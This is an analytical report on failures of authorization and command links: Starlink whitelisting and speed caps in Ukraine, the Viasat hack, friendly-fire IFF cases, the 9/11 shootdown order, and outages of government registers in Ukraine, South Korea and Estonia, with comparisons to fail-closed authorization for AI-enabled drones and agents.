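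Russians also tried to get smuggled terminals onto the list. Russian handlers paid Ukrainian residents to register terminals in their own names, and Ukraine's prisoner-of-war agency said the handlers were also blackmailing the families of captured soldiers into doing it. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ruslan Leviev, founder of the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, thought soldiers might also be able to change their terminals' serial numbers. The list recorded which terminal was connecting and who had vouched for it, but neither fact proves who is using the terminal.

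The 256 Cyber Assault Division, a Ukrainian hacker group, exploited this search for a way back in by setting up fake registration services on the messaging app Telegram. According to The Insider, the group collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals, almost $6,000 in fees and the names of 31 Ukrainians willing to register terminals for Russian forces. Ukraine's defense ministry confirmed the operation. Anyone planning for the loss of an authorization system should expect similar deception, because soldiers who have just lost access will be eager to try anything that might restore it.

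It is uncertain how far Russian units had recovered by late 2026. The six months that Ukrainian officials had estimated for rebuilding ended in August, and Russia's air campaign was growing by the fall. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reported that Ukraine's prime minister said in November that Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month, 12 times the August figure. But the number of drones launched is poor evidence of whether a company commander near the front can see live video again. Ukraine also retook at least 277 square kilometers around Lyman over the summer, which is consistent with a lasting weakness in Russian command but has many other possible explanations.

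### The speed cap on Ukraine's own links

Starshield, the service that had kept Ukraine's drones exempt from the first speed limit, runs on the Starlink satellites but has stronger encryption. Ukrainian pilots use it to steer interceptors into Russian drones and to strike targets up to about 200 kilometers behind the front. Musk says the US government owns and controls Starshield.

Overnight into October 14, 2026, these links began to fail when drones flew fast. The 7th Air Assault Corps told NV that its drones were losing the signal for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at 110 to 120 km/h (*Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h*, 2026). The drones stayed in the air but were harder to control, and at those speeds they would travel 300 to 670 meters during each gap. One of the corps' drone units canceled some of its missions that day. Beskrestnov, now an adviser to President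 Volodymyr Zelensky, said Ukrainian forces had received no warning.

Reports of the speed limit varied from day to day. The activist Serhii Sternenko, who first made the problem public, initially put it at 160 km/h and later reported failures at 60 to 70. The defense ministry said that same evening that links now worked at up to 160, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* (2026). Meduza reported that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h on October 15 and rose again a day later, but a defense ministry source told Reuters on October 15 that terminals worked at up to 160. Some of the disagreement may come from units testing different equipment, and no official specification has appeared to settle it.

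Even under the milder limit, some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their earlier speed, Cook reports. Slowing a drone from 320 to 160 km/h increases its flight time to a target 200 kilometers away from about 38 minutes to 75, which gives Russian air defenses twice as long to shoot it down. Drones that must accelerate hard at launch might not get off the ground. Interceptors could not keep up with the jet-powered drones they were supposed to hit.

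The cap ended on October 24, after ten days. The defense ministry said it was recording stable connections above 400 km/h (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). The military damage is disputed even within Ukraine. Commanders had reported lost drones and disrupted missions (Blann and Morton, 2026, *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*). But Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, told Ukrainian media that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had hurt civilians more.

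### Who gave the order?

The most specific account came from Reuters on October 15, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Two US officials and a Western official said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed, and that the order came from inside the White House. They did not say who made the decision or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official separately said Kyiv had heard the same from Washington.

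The denials do not fully settle whether the White House made such a request. A senior US official told Reuters that the president had never made one, but the White House did not answer when asked whether somebody else there had. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions. Musk said that any limits on Starshield were up to the US military or the president.

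On October 24 Musk added another explanation, which Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, sets beside the others. Ukraine, he said, had broken the terms of the civilian Starlink service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and SpaceX had closed that "loophole" the week before. Musk's two statements are compatible if SpaceX restricted the civilian service and the government restricted Starshield. The loophole would not explain why interceptors slowed down, though, since Musk also said that the civilian service allowed defensive use. (The terms on Starlink's website are stricter and exclude both offensive and defensive weapons.)

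The timing suggests political pressure. President Trump had been pushing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the midterm elections. At a meeting in Miami on October 9, five days before the cap, US envoys told Ukrainian officials they were frustrated that the attacks continued. Zelensky saw the cap as retaliation. Nine US senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the department or its contractors had played a part. A White House order is the most likely explanation, given the timing and Reuters's sources, but those sources are anonymous and nobody has published such an order.

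### The cap returns in November

On November 12 Zelensky announced that the disruptions had returned. According to *Ukraine hit by new "systematic" Starshield restrictions, says Zelensky* (Cook, 2026), soldiers had reported them along more than 700 miles of front and in Russian-occupied areas, and Zelensky called them "systematic speed restrictions" rather than random errors. *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (Ravid, 2026) notes that the slowdown coincided with a meeting between US envoys and Vladimir Putin. SpaceX told Ukraine that it was a technical issue, an explanation made public through a Ukrainian diplomat and an American journalist, but Zelensky did not believe it.

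Soldiers' later accounts make a technical fault seem unlikely. On November 27, a senior member of the Ukrainian military said that the restrictions applied only over Russian-occupied Ukrainian territory, according to *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026). A fault could affect one region, but it would be a strange coincidence if it followed the line of occupation. Another military source said that some strike missions had suffered extremely high drone losses and that commanders had called off others. The restrictions particularly affected the Fire Point FP-2, which carries up to 200 kilograms of explosives as far as 700 kilometers. Both sources are anonymous and come from the side that wants the restrictions lifted.

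Zelensky also blamed the speed cap for Russian hits on electrical substations, because interceptors lost their link above about 160 km/h. ISW expected the cap to put more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles. The limits were still in place at the end of November, more than two weeks after Zelensky's announcement.

### Earlier interruptions

Ukraine had known since 2022 that its access depended on decisions made elsewhere. The Insider, citing Reuters's sources, reports that Musk ordered Starlink shut down that fall during the Ukrainian counteroffensive in the Kherson region. The sources said he feared a Russian nuclear response. Ukrainian naval drones heading for the Russian fleet near Crimea also had no coverage. Musk has said that Starlink was never active there and that he refused a request to turn it on. Ukrainian units also reportedly lost their Starlink-based command system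 when they entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

An accident had a similar effect on July 24, 2025, when a failure in SpaceX's software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours. Ukrainian drone units along the front lost their video, and the soldiers had no immediate way to tell whether the outage was accidental or deliberate.

### How close is this to an AI authorization check?

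A Starlink terminal in a trench can have power, a clear view of the sky and a trained operator and still be useless because a remote computer doesn't list it as authorized. A drone that needs a valid credential before it fires would depend in the same way on whoever controls the credentials. Ukraine persuaded SpaceX, which runs Starlink, to shut off the terminals Russian forces were using.

In February the check worked as its owners intended, since the Russian units had never been entitled to the service. The October cap, by contrast, hit authorized users who had built their operations around the link. That is closer to the danger an armed force would face with its own AI systems, although the cap did not cut off service completely. Musk said in October that the Ukrainian front would collapse immediately without Starlink. Russia's experience is some evidence against so sudden a collapse,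 but Ukraine relies on the service much more heavily than Russia did, and nobody has tested the claim.

When the Starlink list blocked a terminal, its users lost video, maps and messages as well as orders, so most of the damage came from losing information. An AI drone that can navigate and track a target on its own would need much less data. A signed approval might take up 500 bytes. Russia's Gonets satellites, which Lapaiev describes as fit only for short text messages, carry about 19.2 kilobits per second, so they could send that approval in about a fifth of a second. A video stream of 2 megabits per second would need about 100 times that capacity. A force could therefore keep sending approvals over a backup link too slow for steering a drone by hand, provided the drone had a receiver for it and the enemy was not jamming that link too.

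The Starlink cutoff may also make the danger look smaller than it is. Russian units could fall back on radios and field telephones because rifles and mortars can be fired without a register check, and a commander could order an assault by voice. A fail-closed drone that accepts only signed approvals would have no such fallback unless its designers had given it another way to receive them.

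## What happened when other command links and codes failed?

Armed forces that lose a command link or an identification code seldom stop altogether. In five cases between 1994 and 2022, most of the people involved used a less secure channel, received orders by an improvised route or decided for themselves. In two of those cases, they killed people on their own side. An enemy attacked the link in only one of the five, and none involved AI, so the cases are better evidence of how people behave when a check fails than of how easily an attacker could make one fail.

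### The Viasat modems

As Russian forces invaded Ukraine on the morning of February 24, 2022, tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe went offline. They connected through KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), an intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and moved through the internal network to the section that manages customers' modems. From there, the intruder sent the modems legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in their memory.

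At 3:02 UTC, equipment inside Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for modems to stay connected. At about 4:15, many modems across Europe began dropping out, and over the next 45 minutes the network lost most of those that had been active in Ukraine. CyberScoop puts the total disabled at 40,000 to 45,000.

This damage lasted, whereas jamming ends when the jammer switches off. Rob Joyce, then cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, said the modems were "down and down hard" and had to go back to the factory, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Viasat repaired some of them remotely, but by March 30 it had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

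The military effect is less clear. On March 15 the Ukrainian cybersecurity official Victor Zhora spoke of "a really huge loss in communications" (Euronews, 2022). Many journalists took this to mean that the army had been unable to coordinate its forces. Zetter's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* describes a later interview in which Zhora rejected that reading. He said that satellite links were only a backup and that the army relied mainly on land lines, which kept working, so the attack had not disrupted coordination.

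Critics told Zetter that Zhora was backing away from his earlier statement. They also pointed out that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites wherever Russia jammed their radios. Zetter's recording of the March briefing partly supports Zhora, because Zhora's answer did not mention the army. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military said it had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, although contracts seen by Reuters show that some military and police units used KA-SAT. Zhora's later account is plausible for communication between headquarters, but it is little evidence about front-line units. As a wartime official, he also had reason to play down a Russian success.

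Jamming may have done more harm. Zetter cites a Washington Post report that Russian jamming at times left Ukrainian leaders with no link to soldiers at the front. Colonel Leonid Khoda, who commanded a tank brigade, said military communications were "completely paralyzed". So commanders traveled to their troops' positions to give orders in person. This kept the chain of command working, but orders moved only as fast as commanders could travel, and the trips presumably put them at some risk.

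Substitute channels can become targets too. *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes how Ukrainian forces came to depend on free encrypted messaging apps such as Signal. Russian intelligence agencies then prioritized breaking into soldiers' phones, which also reveal where the soldiers are.

The Viasat attack also cut the remote connection to about 6,000 wind turbines in Germany. The turbines kept running without remote supervision because they did not need authorization to operate, whereas a fail-closed machine would have stopped.

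### Russia's Era phones

Russian officers reportedly lost a secure link early in the invasion. Their army had an encrypted phone system called Era, which was supposed to work in all conditions. In an intercepted call, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, reported the death of General Vitaly Gerasimov to a superior in the Russian city of Tula. The Daily Beast's *FSB officer caught lamenting death of Vitaly Gerasimov in intercepted call* quotes Christo Grozev of the investigative group Bellingcat, who said the officer asked to talk over Era and was told it was not working. They continued over an ordinary phone with a local SIM card while Ukraine listened. The call revealed the general's death, and Bellingcat identified the superior from his phone number.

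Grozev suggested that Era failed because it needs 3G or 4G mobile service and Russian forces had destroyed the cell towers around Kharkiv. If so, the Russian army disabled its own secure link by damaging Ukraine's mobile network.

That explanation has an obvious weakness, which a contributor to a cryptography mailing list raised in *Russian "ERA" cryptophone fiasco* by asking why ordinary phones still worked if the towers were down. Asia Times raised the possibility of deliberate disinformation, since plenty of mobile traffic continued in the war zone and Russian soldiers were reportedly calling home on stolen Ukrainian phones. But Era could have lost its signal while ordinary phones still worked, because an ordinary voice call can use an older 2G signal that Era could not use. The recording is decent evidence that Era failed for two officers on one day, but weak evidence of why it failed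 or how many others lost access.

Russian soldiers also used insecure phones for reasons unrelated to Era. Schneier's *Ukraine Intercepting Russian Soldiers' Cell Phone Calls* quotes the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, who said many soldiers took their own phones to the front to call their families. The post also quotes a source who recalled a 2013 attempt to replace defense ministry staff's iPhones with a Russian model. Staff kept the iPhones as second phones because they worked much better. People may therefore bypass an inconvenient secure channel even when it is working.

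### The shootdown order of September 11, 2001

On September 11, 2001, the US vice president authorized fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners, but the order never reached the pilots it was meant for, according to the 9/11 Commission. The fighters then over Washington were from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia and took orders from NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, through its northeast sector in upstate New York.

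Before September 11, 2001, NORAD's default was not to fire on a commercial aircraft. It understood that only the president or the secretary of defense could order one destroyed. Its hijacking procedures did not provide for an interception, only for a fighter to follow the airliner discreetly from five miles behind.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93, the last hijacked plane, crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back |
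| 10:07 | The northeast sector learns that United 93 has been hijacked |
| 10:10 | The sector's pilots over Washington hear that they have "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10–10:15 | Vice President Cheney, in a White House shelter, authorizes fighters to engage |
| 10:14–10:19 | A White House officer repeatedly relays the authorization to the Pentagon's command center |
| 10:31 | The order reaches the northeast sector in a chat message |
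| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Rumsfeld that the pilots have the order |

The authorization took between 16 and 21 minutes to get from the shelter to the sector, whose commander did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two officers below him were unsure how the pilots would, or should, act on it. The pilots' only instruction was to identify each aircraft's type and tail number. Cheney believed that the pilots had permission to fire and had already shot down two planes.

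The link was poor, although nobody was attacking it. The line between the president and the shelter kept cutting out, and equipment problems helped keep the civilian aviation agency off the military's conference call for its first 48 minutes. Better radios would not have prevented the last failure, which happened after the message had arrived. Officers who had never practiced for such an order received it in a chat window and hesitated.

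The order also changed as it was relayed. The version that reached the Pentagon allowed fighters to engage if they verified that an aircraft was hijacked, but the version that reached the sector allowed them to shoot down aircraft that did not respond. A signed credential would have exposed the change.

Another set of pilots got permission by a different route. General David Wherley, who commanded an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington, had heard that the Secret Service wanted fighters in the air. He called and reached an agent who was on a second phone with a colleague at the White House. The colleague said the instructions came from Cheney. Wherley told the pilots who launched from 10:42 onward to fly "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot.

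By 10:45, two groups of fighters were circling Washington under very different rules. Neither the president nor the vice president knew about the Andrews fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew of them that morning. The improvised route for authorization was faster than the official one, but it put pilots with permission to kill outside the military chain of command.

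Both groups could have made a terrible mistake. The Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had not crashed. The order reached the sector 8 to 18 minutes after that, so pilots who waited for it would probably have let the plane through. But at about 10:30 the shelter received a report of another hijacked plane only 5 to 10 miles away, and Cheney again authorized fighters to engage, though the aircraft was actually a medical helicopter.

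### How a friend-or-foe query works

The hijackers had switched off the transponders on three of the four airliners. A transponder is a radio that automatically answers queries from the ground or other aircraft, and air traffic controllers relied on its signal for a plane's identity and altitude. Armed forces use a version called identification friend or foe (IFF) to avoid shooting at their own side. A fighter or missile battery sends a coded query to an unknown aircraft, whose transponder returns a coded reply. If the reply is valid, the sender's display marks the aircraft as a friend.

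GAO, the US Congress's investigative agency, described the system's modes in its review of the 1994 shootdown. Mode I had 32 possible codes and served as a general signal. Mode II had 4,096 and identified the individual aircraft. Mode III, which civilian aircraft also used, was not secure. Mode IV was encrypted and worked only if both sides had loaded compatible codes.

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An enemy won't answer, but neither will a friend with a broken transponder or the wrong codes. Let *h* be the share of unknown aircraft that are hostile and *f* the chance that a friend fails to answer. If enemies never give a valid reply, the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile is

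$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{h}{h + (1-h)f}$$

Suppose friendly aircraft fail to answer 2% of the time. If half of all unknown aircraft are hostile, a silent one is hostile 98% of the time. If only one in a hundred is hostile, a silent one is hostile about a third of the time, and shooting at every silent aircraft would destroy about two friendly ones for each enemy.

Forces still treat an aircraft's silence as a sign that it may be hostile, because waiting for better evidence can be fatal if it is an enemy. Unlike the loss of a commander's approval, which prevents a shot, the loss of a friendly IFF reply removes a protection against one. An adversary who blocked IFF replies might therefore get a force to fire on its own aircraft.

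### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser through a no-fly zone that the fighters were patrolling.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) found that the president of the Air Force's accident board was mistaken in concluding that the fighters received no Mode I reply because the helicopters were using the wrong code. The coalition used different Mode I codes inside and outside the zone, and the helicopters had kept the outside code. But an Air Force task force determined that, with the settings the lead pilot said he had used, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply on some of his attempts, whatever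 the code. During the same minutes, an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other planes, was receiving friendly replies from the helicopters.

Nobody has explained the missing encrypted reply. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said he had received a positive Mode IV response at first. Nine days later, he testified that the response had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly. Tests found no fault that would have stopped his fighter from displaying the reply.

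When no reply came, the pilots still had to identify the helicopters by eye before they could fire. Each made a single pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the markings. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and took them for Hinds, a type of attack helicopter that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman, who had looked for two or three seconds, answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but investigators thought the lead pilot could reasonably have heard it as a confirmation.

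Other safeguards failed too. The pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS, whose crew knew that Black Hawks were in the area but did not tell the pilots. Standing orders also required the pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who had the authority to stop an attack, but they didn't contact him. He knew about the interception but did not expect them to fire so quickly. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an officer in the same role who told them to break off another interception.

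They had time to ask, because the helicopters posed no threat and one official estimated that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refueled and still caught the helicopters inside the zone. The operation's commander suspected that they hurried partly out of rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due 10 to 15 minutes later. GAO wrote that it was hard to predict whether contacting the officer would have changed the outcome.

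The military's corrections combined IFF with other safeguards. Before entering the zone, every aircraft now had to get spoken confirmation that its Mode IV was working. The Black Hawks got radios that could reach the fighters, and crews painted white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades. The daily flight schedule began listing the helicopters' flight times instead of just "as required".

### A Tornado over Kuwait, 2003

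Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) shows how a missing reply could contribute more directly to a decision to fire.

The battery's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the crew. The classification depended on flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The crew queried the track, got no answer and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they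 had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British inquiry found identification problems in both the Tornado and the battery. The Tornado's IFF had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Its power supply had probably failed, which might not have set off a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home with a broken IFF, but the crew did not know that theirs was broken. The battery could query in the encrypted Mode 4, and a reply in that mode would have prevented the attack. The battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

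Poor communications made the identification problem worse. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry thought this might help explain the missing Mode 1 codes. The weak link also gave the crew a poorer picture of the aircraft around them. With a better one, they would probably have recognized the Tornado as friendly. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defense without headquarters' approval. This form of pre-delegation made the weak link more dangerous because the crew could act without the information the link normally carried.

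The US military's investigation found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That is more worrying than if somebody had broken the rules, because another crew following them might have done the same. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete a successful query and reply after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

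False alarms also make up a larger share of all alarms when real attacks are rare, as they were in the war. A Pentagon advisory board quoted by MIT Technology Review called the Patriots a "substantial success" because they shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But the board thought flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength had led to the deployment of too many batteries. There were 62, about seven for every missile shot down.

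### Friendly fire since then

Similar faults contributed to a shootdown in the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, when the US cruiser Gettysburg hit an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The ship's IFF and the data network it shared with the carrier's jets had been failing for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the carrier's strike group had done little about the IFF faults. A new shift had just taken over without knowing the IFF was malfunctioning, so the returning jets appeared as unknown contacts, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The ship's crew fired even though other information should have made it clear the jets were friendly. Nobody died, but a second jet was nearly hit. The Navy also blamed poor joint training and a lack of cohesion in the strike group, according to Janes.

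Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026, during the US campaign against Iran, according to Congressional Research Service figures reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). The US military also attributed the crash of an F-16 near Iran on December 4 to friendly fire (*Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran*, Aviation Week, 2026). These losses show that the danger remains, but friendly fire can have many causes besides a failed code.

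### How far can famous failures be trusted?

People kept going in these cases because they could find a substitute for whatever had failed, such as a local SIM card, a Secret Service agent's telephone or a quick look from a cockpit. Each substitute lacked some of the original's protection. The SIM card had no encryption, the telephone route bypassed the military command, and the look was too brief to make out the markings. An AI system limited to the fallbacks its designers built in is less prone to hasty improvisation, but more likely to stop completely than these human cases suggest.

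The cases are also a biased sample, because militaries investigate failures that kill people or destroy aircraft. According to GAO's review, the operation had flown for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 hours without a major accident before the Black Hawks were lost. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the outside code inside the zone and that nobody had told them it was wrong. So the same error had occurred on many flights that ended safely, and nobody investigated those.

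The bias probably also hides stoppages. A patrol that turns back because its radio is dead leaves no wreckage and rarely gets an inquiry, so forces may stop more often than they did in the famous cases. The Starlink cutoff is a partial check because journalists covered it as it happened, and most Russian units carried on then too. But armies at war have good reason to hide the days when they could not communicate.

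Luck also affects which failures become famous. On September 11, the Langley pilots had no permission to fire, but this did no harm because United 93's passengers had already brought the plane down. If the plane had reached the Capitol while armed fighters circled overhead, the undelivered order might now be the best-known example of the harm a fail-closed rule can cause.

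## Can a government be paralyzed through its registers and identity systems?

A civil administration depends on registers and electronic identity much as an army depends on its command links. Suppose the finance ministry's payment agent prepares a payment to a new supplier. The company register shows whether the supplier exists and who may sign for it. The official who must approve the payment logs in with an electronic certificate, and a document system records the approval. If any of these systems is down, neither the official nor the agent can lawfully pay, even if the official is at work and the money is in the account.

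Attacks, accidents and security flaws have disabled government registers and identity systems in Ukraine, South Korea, Estonia and the Netherlands. Some services stopped for weeks, but all four governments kept working, partly because staff could return to paper. None of these cases involved AI agents, which cannot switch to paper as staff can.

### The attack on Ukraine's registers

On December 19, 2024, hackers attacked the registers that Ukraine's Justice Ministry runs. They targeted nearly 60 databases, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Ukraine war*. The ministry suspended all of its registers for security reasons, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel, so the ministry itself caused part of the stoppage. Ukraine's security service suspected a group from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Justice Minister Olha Stefanishyna said the attackers had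 prepared for months.

The worst effects were on property. The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients in *Ukraine* (2025) that most sales and long leases of buildings and land in the country had to wait because the real estate register was unavailable. Applications for some state payments were also delayed, and parents of three children could not apply for a draft deferment through the government's app, Diia, until the civil registry was running again.

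Other legal acts continued. Civil registration offices recorded births, deaths, marriages and divorces on paper. According to the ministry's list in Volianska's *What notaries without registers can now formalize*, notaries could still certify wills, powers of attorney, translations and signatures, including the signature on a parent's consent for a child to travel abroad.

The ministry's test was whether an act required checking data in the registers. A will mostly records what one person wants, so a notary can certify it now and enter it later. A sale is valid only if the seller still owns the apartment, which a notary has to check in the register. Two notaries working offline could each certify a sale of the same apartment to a different buyer, and entering both sales later would reveal the conflict without resolving it. This is again the CAP theorem's trade-off between consistency and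 availability, and Ukraine chose consistency for property and availability for wills.

The ministry brought the registers back in stages, starting with those that notaries needed most.

| Date | Days after the attack | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| December 30 | 11 | Powers of attorney, inheritance, special notarial forms |
| January 4 | 16 | Births, marriages, divorces, name changes and deaths |
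| January 9 | 21 | Companies, sole traders and public organizations |
| January 20 | 32 | Real estate, claims on movable property, debt enforcement, bankruptcy, people convicted or in custody |

Restoring the Ministry of Justice's registers after the Russian cyberattack was initially expected to take one to two weeks. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Work of Ministry of Justice's registers fully restored after Russian cyberattack* (2025), notaries still could not use the real estate register on January 20 because staff were updating its data, and links to the tax, migration and border services were only just resuming.

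The paper records then had to be entered into the computers. *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (Kryzhnyi, 2024) reports that notaries had five business days to enter whatever they had done without the first three registers. The ministry itself entered the civil records, and the paper certificates stayed valid in the meantime (*Civil registry restored after cyberattack in Ukraine*, Komersant Ukrainian, 2025). That legal rule mattered as much as the paper, because it meant that a couple who married during the outage were married from that day, even if no database showed it yet.

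The hackers claimed to have destroyed all the data, including backup copies in Poland. Stefanishyna said no data was lost. The registers' return makes total destruction very unlikely, but it doesn't prove that every record survived. Baker McKenzie advised property owners to check their entries and keep their title documents ready. Stefanishyna had also said that the attack did not affect Diia, but the Estonian authority reported that several Diia services failed because they could not reach their databases. Both statements can be true if Stefanishyna was referring only to the app itself.

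### The Daejeon fire

South Korea lost far more systems at once in an accident. On September 26, 2025, workers in a government data center in Daejeon were moving lithium batteries out of a server room to reduce the risk of fire. One battery sparked and started a fire that took about 22 hours to put out. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and operators shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat, according to Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. As in Ukraine, most of the systems went down because the people responsible for them switched them off.

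Those figures add up to 647, the number the government gave at the time. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a reform plan from South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), raises the total to 709.

The fire also took down the mobile identity card, which people use to identify themselves to public and private services. According to a notice at the government complex in Seoul, people could not use the card to enter. Engineers had it working again by 10 p.m. on September 28, about two days after the fire began (Biometric Update's *South Korea gradually brings digital government services back online after fire*), though the government could not yet issue new cards.

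The disruption also affected GPKI, the government certificate system that South Korean civil servants use to identify themselves when logging in. The Asia Business Daily's *Differences in Government IT System Recovery Speed* reports that the finance ministry expected delays in restoring GPKI, so it planned to run its month-end receipts and transfers with its own passwords, one-time codes and internal approval system. The education ministry prepared to use a separate certificate system of its own. It is unclear how many officials were locked out.

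The day after the fire, The Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that ministries had lost all access to Onnara, the shared system they use to draft and approve documents. The prime minister's office had also lost its email, so officials sent journalists the materials for an emergency meeting over KakaoTalk, a commercial messaging app. On the first working day after the fire, some ministries were processing urgent documents by hand, according to The Korea Times' *Network outage forces gov't services to turn to paper documents* (2025).

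The trade ministry lost 21 systems. It took applications for electricity business permits in person and reviewed exports of strategic goods by email (The Asia Business Daily's *In-Person Permit Applications and Email Export Reviews*). Governments control strategic goods because of their military uses, so the ministry was doing a security check through a channel that nobody had designed for it. In Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, the fire service lost the system that locates emergency callers' phones and began working with the police to share the police system. The national purchasing platform was also down and had no substitute, so all bids and orders scheduled from September 29 stopped (The Asia Business Daily's *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems* (2025)).

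By that afternoon, engineers had restored 73 of the 647 systems. Of the 36 that the government rated most essential, 20 were working by early evening. Full recovery took 95 days, until December 30.

Recovery took 95 days because no system in the data center had a live duplicate running elsewhere. According to an interview in the committee's plan, one agency asked in March 2024 for a backup of a top-rated system, but the data center refused until the policy on backups was settled. The government had also finished a dedicated backup center in Gongju in May 2023 but had not opened it, mainly for lack of money. The same lack of money would have helped an attacker trying to cause a long outage.

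### A failure of the login itself

An earlier South Korean failure more closely resembles an attack on an authorization check. On November 17, 2023, local officials across the country could not access Saeol, the network they use to process residents' requests. Officials have to go through GPKI, the government's certificate system, to do this work, according to *Experts blast government's shoddy response to administrative portal crash*, and a network device connected to that system had failed. Investigators later traced the fault to a router that was losing data and found no sign of hacking (The Korea Times' *Failure in network router cause of dayslong disruption of gov't service network* (2023)).

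During a government network outage in South Korea, residents could not get their documents online or in person, even though offices were open and staffed. Kim (2023) reported in *South Korea's digital reputation dented by government network outage* that central and local government handled their own business on paper for a full day while services to the public paused. Counter staff cannot serve as a fallback if they need the same login as the website.

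In 2023, a router fault in South Korea's national communications network affected 189 systems. Regulations allowed 105 minutes to fix such a fault, and the repair took two days. State auditors found that the monitoring system raised an alert at 1:42 a.m., but staff in the main control room routinely kept the alert window closed and did not learn of the problem until 8:40, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection Releases Findings on 2023 National Communications Network*. An attacker who disabled the same router would have had nearly seven hours before those staff noticed.

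### When defenders have to cancel their own credentials

An adversary can also make a government doubt its credentials, and disabling them may then be the only safe choice. Estonia faced this problem in 2017 and had time to prepare.

On August 30 of that year, researchers told the Estonian authorities of a flaw in the chip inside about 800,000 identity cards, in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonians use the card to log in and to sign documents. Someone with enough money for computing power could work out a card's secret key from its public key and then sign as the cardholder.

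Estonia left the cards working for 65 days and used the time to write a software update, which it released on October 25. It then suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards from November 3. By then the researchers had published their findings, so more people knew how to attempt the attack. Cardholders could update from a home computer or at a police service point, and the police opened temporary desks in shopping centers, according to the authority's account, *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

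Estonia first suspended the certificates, which is reversible, so a cardholder who missed the date could still repair the card. Other countries with the same flawed chip revoked their certificates outright, which is final. By the end of March 2018, Estonians had renewed 494,000 cards, including 95% of those in electronic use, and the state then revoked almost 300,000 that remained (the Estonian authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018)). The authority knew of no case of anyone abusing the flaw.

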